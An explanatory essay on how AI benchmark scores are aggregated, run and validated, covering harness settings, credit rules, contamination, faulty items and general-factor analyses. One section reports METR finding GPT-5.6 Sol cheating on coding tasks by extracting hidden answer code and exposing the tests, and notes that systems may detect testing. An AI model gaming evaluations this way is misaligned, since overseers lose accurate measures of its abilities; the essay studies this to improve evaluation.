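A profile still requires some weighting because the evaluator has to combine task results into a score for each faculty. An overall verdict also requires a rule for combining the faculty scores. Burnell and colleagues, for example, describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings, and one below it in any faculty as likely to struggle in some. Requiring a system to be above the median in all ten is a minimum rule, so a high score in one faculty cannot make up for a low score in another.

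Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is much harder than being an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would do it. The share is higher in practice because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, only about one adult in 11 would qualify. An evaluator who uses this rule should therefore report what share of the human sample passes it.

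### What a single number is good for

A single number makes it easy to follow progress and make forecasts that others can check. It would be much harder to make a clear forecast about ten separate numbers. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an AGI Score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

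Deciding in advance how to calculate a total score also limits cherry-picking. A company that publishes only a profile can highlight its best domain one year and a different one the next. An average is less noisy than the individual domain scores too, because random errors in ten domains partly cancel out.

But the total can make progress look smoother than it is. It rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, released 29 months later, and a straight line through those scores would reach 95% around September 2028. Both models scored zero on memory storage, though, and a total of 95% requires at least half marks in that domain, because the other nine are worth only 90 points. *Continual Learning*, a response to the AGI Score, argues that this lack of progress makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. That may be too strong, but the rise in the total can't be used to predict when memory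 will improve. Memory could improve suddenly, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did after the best had stayed below 1% for months.

A profile is better than a single score for deciding what to fix or how to use a system. For example, GPT-5 has the same AGI Score as an imaginary model that scores 57% in every domain. GPT-5 would be the better mathematics tutor for a single lesson, but the other model might be better at remembering over a whole term what a pupil found difficult.

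The same problem affects commercial rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in April that GPT-5.5 led its Intelligence Index by three points. The model also had the highest accuracy the company had recorded on its factual knowledge test, but it did worse than other leading models on hallucination, meaning confident false answers. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions might care more about hallucination than about the lead on the index.

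### Publishing the profile first, then the total and its range

An evaluator can have the benefits of both by publishing the profile first, and then a total together with its rule and the results of other reasonable rules. For GPT-5 in 2025, the summary under the profile could be:

| What to report | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Weakest domain | Long-term memory storage, 0% |
| Total, with equal weights and an arithmetic mean | 57% |
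| Range if each domain counts for 5% to 15% | 43.5% to 70.5% |
| Total if storage and retrieval form one domain | 61% |
| Total with a geometric mean | 0%, or 49% with one more point for memory storage |

The evaluator should choose the main rule to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and do so before seeing any results, to avoid favouring a particular system. If one ability can replace another, as when a translator makes up for a small vocabulary by looking words up, an arithmetic mean is reasonable. If a task needs both abilities, as surgery needs both knowledge and steady hands, the rule should allow little or no compensation between them. An evaluator can also pair the average with minimums for essential domains, as with levels. GPT-5's 57% would then come with a note that it falls below the minimum for memory.

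Comparisons between systems need the same check, though sometimes the profiles alone show which system ranks higher. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights or exponent can put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each beat the other on some of the 17 benchmarks, so their order depends on the rule for combining the results, and anyone who ranks them should say so.

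Rules for scoring individual questions can matter just as much. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored the same 615 questions with a standard rule and a stricter one called Complete Answer scoring. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3 Flash grew from 3.3 points to 14.5. Claude Fable 5 also moved from just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 to just ahead, but the two were so close under both rules that the change may be due to chance. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared nine ways of scoring multiple-choice tests. In one set of rankings, GPT-5 came first under all nine, while GPT-5.2 ranged from 3rd to 22nd. Someone who saw only one of those rankings couldn't tell how much each model's position depended on the scoring method.

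## Fixing the test conditions and keeping the items sound

Any rule for combining scores takes them as given, but each score depends on how the evaluator ran the test and whether the questions were sound. In July 2026, OpenAI changed two settings in the harness around GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.4%. The comparison is rough because the official test uses different games, but changing the settings seems to have raised the score by more percentage points than changing the model did.

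### The model or the whole system

Testers used to evaluate a model checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained network. A product built on a model now usually adds standing instructions, tools, the ability to change files or websites, and sometimes calls to other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing all of this together. Companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and the parts may not be separable, so outsiders would struggle to isolate the model. Even if they succeeded, the model's score wouldn't show how the product performs in use.

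The main objection is that a better harness would make the same model seem more intelligent, which Burnell and colleagues compare to handing a person a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's results complicate this comparison. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code during ARC-AGI-3 games. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no programming tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But Astra was closer to building a calculator than to being handed one, because the harness supplied only a place to run code and Astra wrote the programs itself.

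Testing the whole system is therefore the better default for claims about a product, as long as the evaluator reports which tools the developer supplied and which the system made during the test. A second run without the supplied tools would show how much they contributed.

A product's name doesn't fully identify the system either. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version available to developers. It also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards that make the released product refuse such requests, so the score is evidence of the model's abilities but not of what a customer could get it to do.

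### How the harness changes a score

ARC Prize published two sets of ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra on the same day, each using a different harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry notes forward, but the model has to select what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also summarises the earlier part of a conversation that grows too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

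| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes scores a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, with the 99.9% run at $18,817 and the 62.7% run at $26,098.

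OpenAI's July experiment helps explain the difference. The official harness it examined discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, the model scored about three times as high and produced about a sixth as much text.

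OpenAI recommends using these settings to compare models because they match how people use its products. It also has a commercial interest in settings that favour its models and belong to its own developer service. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which gives all companies the same minimal conditions. But people remember their own reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one.

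Readers can still mix up scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table also puts the two scores side by side, with a footnote about Astra's harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

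### Full or partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports a best score of 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI systems became more than three times as good in under three months.

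The 20.6% is a binary score, which counts only tasks that the system completed in full. The 72.6% is a partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task that the system got right. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, sets out the formulas. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) ÷ N

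binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) ÷ N

A system that gets 70% of the way through every task has a partial score of 70% and a binary score of zero. A system that completes 70% of the tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 70% on both.

Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, so the credit rule alone accounts for 34 of the 52 points between 20.6% and 72.6%. Even 54.8% and 72.6% aren't directly comparable, because XLANG Lab used all 108 tasks in the benchmark's June release, while OpenAI used only the 82 tasks in the August release that work without internet access. The 72.6% is better compared with the other partial scores OpenAI lists for the same release and tasks, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

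The credit rule can also change which system ranks higher. These are the June results for agents that could make several tool calls per step.

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Text produced per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 tokens | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 tokens | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 tokens | $26 |

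GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but well behind on completed tasks. An employer who wants expense claims filed without supervision should look at the score for completed tasks, because a claim that is 90% finished still needs a person to finish it. A researcher tracking progress will learn more from the partial-credit score, which can rise before a system completes a single task. Reporting both scores takes no extra testing.

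Marking can vary too. On OSWorld 2.0, most checkpoints are automatic checks of files and settings, but a language model judges checkpoints worth about 12% of the total score. A language model also plays the user when a task requires the agent to ask a question. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both judge and simulated user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same Qwen model for both roles and for the agent under test, so the model partly marked its own work. Its agent could also send commands directly to the operating system, while the main official agents typically relied on the mouse and keyboard.

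### Attempts and computing budget

Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, p, the share solved within k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with p = 0.559 and k = 4, this gives about 96%, far above the actual 68.7%. So the model probably had little chance on some tasks, however often it tried, and would have solved others almost every time. Comparing results from one attempt and from several therefore helps distinguish an unreliable system from one that lacks an ability.

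Scoring the best of four attempts also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An automatic check may do this for code. With legal advice, the client would need another lawyer to choose among the four answers, so the score for a single attempt is more relevant.

The budget for each attempt can also decide how models rank. In the June tests of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 did best when each task allowed only about 37,000 tokens, but more steps barely improved its binary score. The Claude models overtook it by using four to six times as many tokens. Allowing several tool calls per step also raised Opus 4.7's score from 13.9% to 18.2%, almost level with the 18.5% that the newer Opus 4.8 scored with one call per step.

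Choosing the best result after the test introduces another bias. OpenAI's launch tables give each model's highest score at any effort setting. If six settings are equally good but chance moves each score by about three points (one standard deviation), the highest of the six will be nearly four points above the true value on average. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is also the highest of six results, but the lowest was 96.7%, so the choice makes little difference there. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on practice items and then running the real test once.

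### When a system breaks the rules

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, summarises a model's programming ability as a *50% time horizon*. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

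Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR estimates the horizon by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and recording how often it succeeds. METR then calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 50% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on what counted as success. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

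| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each rule rests on a different assumption. Counting a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding cheating runs would be reasonable if cheating happened at random, but the exclusion removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the middle interval very wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that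 the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

METR believes that prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Systems may detect that they are being tested or exploit flaws in the test, so an evaluator should examine records of the runs as well as the scores. The evaluator should also report how often the system broke the rules and give the result under each way of counting those runs.

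### Contamination and private items

Even under fixed conditions, a score means little if the system has already seen the answers. Contamination usually happens in training, but not always. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes *search-time contamination*, in which an agent with web access finds the test's instructions or answers during the test. Inside a company, the answers may also be in the documents the agent searches, or developers may train a later model on records of earlier tests.

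An evaluator can block the web for tasks that don't need it. For tasks that do, Dong and colleagues recommend dating the questions and the correct answers, because a correct answer about today's train times may be wrong next month.

Private items protect against most of these problems, but the protection weakens with use. Hawkins notes that repeated queries to the same test data can compromise a competition. If a developer submits 50 versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score, that version may do better on those items than on new ones, even though nobody has read the items. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers, so the evaluator has to trust the company not to keep them.

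Another safeguard is to use items newer than the training data, which Hawkins calls out-of-time testing. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench. It was concerned that Astra might have seen the older software flaws in the test, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
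| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination could explain the drop, or the newer flaws may just be harder to exploit. To help distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could give both sets to a model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model did equally well on both, contamination would be a more likely explanation for Astra's drop.

### Faulty questions and faulty marking

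In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix bugs in real software, and automated tests check each fix. Its 500 problems had already been through a round of human review. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5%, the tests required particular code details and rejected working fixes.

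OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, where faults are more likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. Faulty problems can also give contaminated models an advantage. OpenAI found that models could reproduce the original human fix for some problems, and a remembered fix passes an over-strict test that a correct new one might fail. Above a certain point, then, a higher score may reflect better memory for the answers rather than better programming.

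OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found serious faults in it too. About 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem, even though answers in mathematics are usually clear-cut. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest part, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

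Dong and colleagues estimated how often such faults lead to wrong verdicts by examining 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including every case where the models disagreed. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One task was to find the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from zero in 24 runs on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others, so no single correction would work for all five.

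If 10.7% of the runs that a checker marks as failures actually succeeded, the benchmark underestimates weak systems the most. A system with an official score of 20% would have completed about 29% of the tasks, while one with a score of 80% would have completed about 82%. The benchmark would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified audit and Dong and colleagues' study both examined only failures, so they could find successes wrongly marked as failures but not the reverse. Such an audit can only raise scores. XLANG Lab looked for both kinds of error in OSWorld 2.0. Two people completed each task from start to finish, and then several AI agents attempted it to expose loopholes. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route, a checker that tests only the stops might accept a driving route.

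Some faults appear only during a test. In *RSIAgent*'s experiments, one of the 82 OSWorld tasks failed to start properly, and the researchers counted it as zero. This lowers a system's score by at most 1.2 points, but that could still decide a close ranking, so evaluators should set the rule for broken items before the test begins.

### Living benchmarks and outside checks

Morris and colleagues want their "living benchmark" to keep gaining tasks because no fixed list can cover everything a general system might do. Testers would keep looking for tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system passes most of the benchmark, including the newly added tasks, Morris and colleagues would treat it as general for practical purposes, reasoning that any undiscovered failures are probably rare or very specialised.

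Scores from different years cannot be compared directly because they come from different questions. Suppose one model scores 60% on the 2026 edition and a newer model scores 55% on the 2027 edition. The evaluator can check whether AI has become worse by giving the older model the 2027 edition. If it scores only 40%, the new edition is harder and the newer model is better. An evaluator should therefore keep some older models available and give each edition of the items, the software environment and the marking rules its own version number.

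Keeping test items private prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. Publishing them all would let anyone check them, but developers could then train on them. Morris and colleagues add that a public test of dangerous abilities could help malicious people build systems that do well on it. Burnell and colleagues propose having an independent third party audit both the private tasks and the results.

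METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far such independence can currently go. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

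Two practices would reduce the conflict between secrecy and checking. Before a test, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the private items, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When a new edition replaces the items, the evaluator could release the old ones so anyone can confirm they match the fingerprint and look for mistakes. Until then, an auditor with no financial tie to the developer could check a random sample of both passes and failures.

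### What every report should state

A reader needs seven pieces of information to interpret a score or compare it with another:

1. **The system.** The exact version of the model, its standing instructions, and whether the usual safeguards were on.
2. **The harness.** The tools it provides, and what the system can remember from one step to the next.
3. **The items.** The edition, the number and selection of items, whether they are private, and when they first became public if they are not.
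4. **The marking.** Full or partial credit, who or what does the marking, and how broken items count.
5. **The budget.** The reasoning effort, time or step limit, cost and number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best of several.
6. **Rule-breaking.** What counts as cheating, how often it happened, and the result under each way of counting it.
7. **The tester.** Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the developer could change or block the report.

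One sentence can report many of the test conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at high reasoning effort, the best of six settings, in a run by ARC Prize that used the Provider Adapter harness and cost $18,817.

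## Whether a score measures general ability and predicts new tasks

A score describes only how a system did on the items in the test, but AGI frameworks use it as evidence of an ability that carries over to other tasks. Researchers can check this inference by asking whether the test measures the ability it is named after (construct validity) and whether its results predict how well a system will do on other tasks (predictive validity). A written driving test, for example, has predictive validity if people with high marks go on to have fewer accidents.

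### Whether AI has a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, g, underlies performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the later evidence. One weighted total of the scores, the first principal component, usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people across a set of tests. Independently built sets of tests give versions of g that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts education, health and performance at work. These correlations justify giving people a summary score, because someone who does well on twenty mental tests will probably do well on a twenty-first.

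The size of the first component depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If K tests all correlate with each other at r:

share of the differences = [1 + (K − 1) × r] ÷ K

Five unrelated tests (r = 0) give 20%, and five tests that correlate at 0.71 give 77%.

Scores on AI benchmarks tend to correlate with each other even more strongly than people's scores on mental tests do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the differences between 591 models on 12 tests. The figure was 75% both for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and on eight Danish-language tests in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024). It was 90% in Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks.

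Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in benchmarks that cover many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer therefore estimated each model's expected performance from its release date and analysed only how far the model was above or below that estimate. The common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it remained, although 19 models are too few for a precise figure.

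A common factor doesn't show that a single ability causes the results. One explanation of g, from 1916, is that each test draws on many small mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of these processes. Abilities may also help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. AI models' scores may also correlate because the models learn from much the same text and developers tune them for the same benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the high correlations as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, in which case adding another of the same kind tells us little about breadth. Ilić and Gignac think "achievement" describes the models' results better than "intelligence", because the results look more like acquired knowledge than like reasoning about new problems.

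Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. A one-factor model fitted Ilić and Gignac's data poorly, so they added a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts their result with a 2023 study by Burnell and others that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that such analyses need tests of nearly every relevant ability, and that psychologists took decades to develop those tests for people.

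This is a serious limitation for judging AGI. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. None tests whether a model remembers what happened last week. Even if one did, the correlations wouldn't reveal a weakness that all the models shared, such as the lack of long-term memory storage in GPT-4 and GPT-5. AI models can therefore have a very strong general factor even if they all lack the same basic ability.

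### The objection that abilities conflict

Gopnik's objection that different abilities can work against each other is compatible with these positive correlations. Large houses tend to have bigger kitchens and bigger bedrooms, but in a house of fixed size, a bigger kitchen leaves less space for bedrooms. Similarly, a large AI model could beat a small one at everything even if developers had to trade one ability against another at any given size.

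Krakauer looked for such trade-offs by removing the general factor from scores on five benchmarks and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the method produces most of this negative average. If a teacher subtracts a pupil's average from her two exam marks, one remainder must be as far below zero as the other is above it, whether or not the subjects conflict. Similarly, if the five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. The average correlation between benchmarks then has to be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, which is very close to Krakauer's result.

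The individual correlations are more informative than their average. After Krakauer removed the general factor, competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school mathematics with programming (+0.53), but school mathematics correlated negatively with graduate-level science (−0.80). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a second dimension, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it did well on agentic tasks, which involve taking actions and using tools, but worse on vision and mathematics.

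These results suggest that models of similar overall ability have different strengths. They don't show that the abilities conflict, because a developer may have put more effort into one ability than another. Researchers could test Gopnik's objection directly by training copies of one model in different ways on the same budget and checking whether gains in one ability come with losses in another.

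Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn calculus, which would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. A test designer could reasonably reply that a test of what people value today is still useful if it predicts how well a system will do at those things, but the designer would then be giving up the claim that the test measures intelligence in general.

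Tests designed for people may also measure something different in machines. Mitchell warns that a machine with a good exam score can't necessarily do what a person with the same score can. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can almost certainly remember a client from one meeting to the next, so examiners don't need to test that ability. An AI system might pass the exam without having it. The evidence that g predicts people's job performance therefore doesn't automatically apply to machines.

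Some categories may not carry over either. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider working memory and processing speed of little use for understanding AI, but *A Definition of AGI* gives the two together a fifth of its total score. Researchers can check whether questions that people find hard are also hard for AI systems. If a system fails easy questions and passes hard ones, its total doesn't mean the same as a person's equal total.

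### Separating ability from difficulty

Even on a test that measures the right ability, a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. Psychologists developed item response theory to deal with this problem, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points out. A common version gives the chance of answering a question correctly as:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. For a system with an ability of 1:

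| Difficulty (b) | Chance if a = 1 | Chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% |

The formula lets an evaluator compare systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems' scores link the tests. Suppose every question in test X has difficulty 0, every question in test Y has the same unknown difficulty, and a is 1 for all questions. System A scores 50% on X, so its ability is 0. System B scores 73% on X, so its ability is 1. B also takes Y and scores 27%, which puts Y's difficulty at 2. System C takes only Y and scores 50%, so its ability is 2, two units above A's.

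This conclusion assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If Y consists of questions about pictures and B is bad at vision, B's low score makes Y look harder than it is, and the estimate of C's ability is too high. Using many linking systems reduces this risk because their individual weaknesses partly cancel out.

Another problem, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that the estimates depend on which systems the evaluator includes. This matters less for people, because the human population changes slowly, but new AI models appear every month and can change the results for older models.

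### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues' own method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), estimates a system's abilities without using any other system's results. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and working out what others think, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three example questions for every level. For instance, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

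The scale for length accounts for questions that combine many easy steps. If a system gets each of ten simple sums right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time, even though the ten sums need no more arithmetic skill than one. A separate percentage measures how hard a question is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%.

GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people, averaging 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

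To find a system's ability on one scale, the researchers:

1. give the system all the questions
2. keep only those on which no other scale has a higher rating than the one they are measuring
3. calculate the share it answers correctly at each level
4. fit an S-shaped curve to these shares and read off the level at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, had an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so the ability score would still be 4.3.

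The ratings also help check construct validity. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required considerable ability on nearly all the other scales, so a low score could have many causes. Several benchmarks on reasoning about time had such a narrow range of difficulty that they could barely distinguish weak systems from strong ones. Few questions across all the benchmarks required understanding other minds.

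#### How well the ratings predicted success

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which new questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and the model's past results. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a predictor based on word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50.

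| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings became less accurate as the questions became less familiar, but they lost less accuracy than the other methods. Their predicted probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks. A model's average score can't show which questions the model is more likely to get right, since it gives every question the same chance of success.

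These results are good evidence that the ratings capture part of what makes questions hard for AI, but weaker evidence that models have 18 separate abilities, because six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. The method also did worse with some stronger models. On new benchmarks it scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of very hard questions, and later models would need even harder ones.

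Other researchers have reused the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a larger test. However, all of these questions are text, so the method's success at predicting scores on a new benchmark doesn't show that it can predict performance at a job.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a system a single number, compared with ADeLe's 18. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, linking them through models tested on more than one, much as system B linked X and Y. A model gets a higher ECI if it does better on harder benchmarks. Individual benchmarks usually stop being informative within one to three years because the best models approach full marks, so linking them allows comparisons between models over a longer period.

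Benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order, which is the argument for using a single score. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

An ECI value has no direct meaning, so Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. For example, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 at its medium reasoning setting. The model scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

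One number can hide several things:

- **Different strengths.** A model that is good at agentic tasks and one that is good at vision could have the same ECI, although a company that needed one of them might have no use for the other.
- **Missing abilities.** If no benchmark in the index tests an ability, a complete lack of it doesn't lower the ECI.
- **Uncertainty about new benchmarks.** In the simple formula above, a rise in a score from 50% to 51% moves the gap between ability and difficulty by 0.04 units, while a rise from 1% to 2% moves it by 0.70. A few lucky or unlucky answers can therefore change the estimated difficulty of a very hard benchmark a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which explains the method behind the index, says it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

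The size of the steps on the scale is also partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The formula above shows why. With a = 1, an evaluator could replace ability θ with A = e^θ and difficulty b with B = e^b, and write:

P(correct) = A ÷ (A + B)

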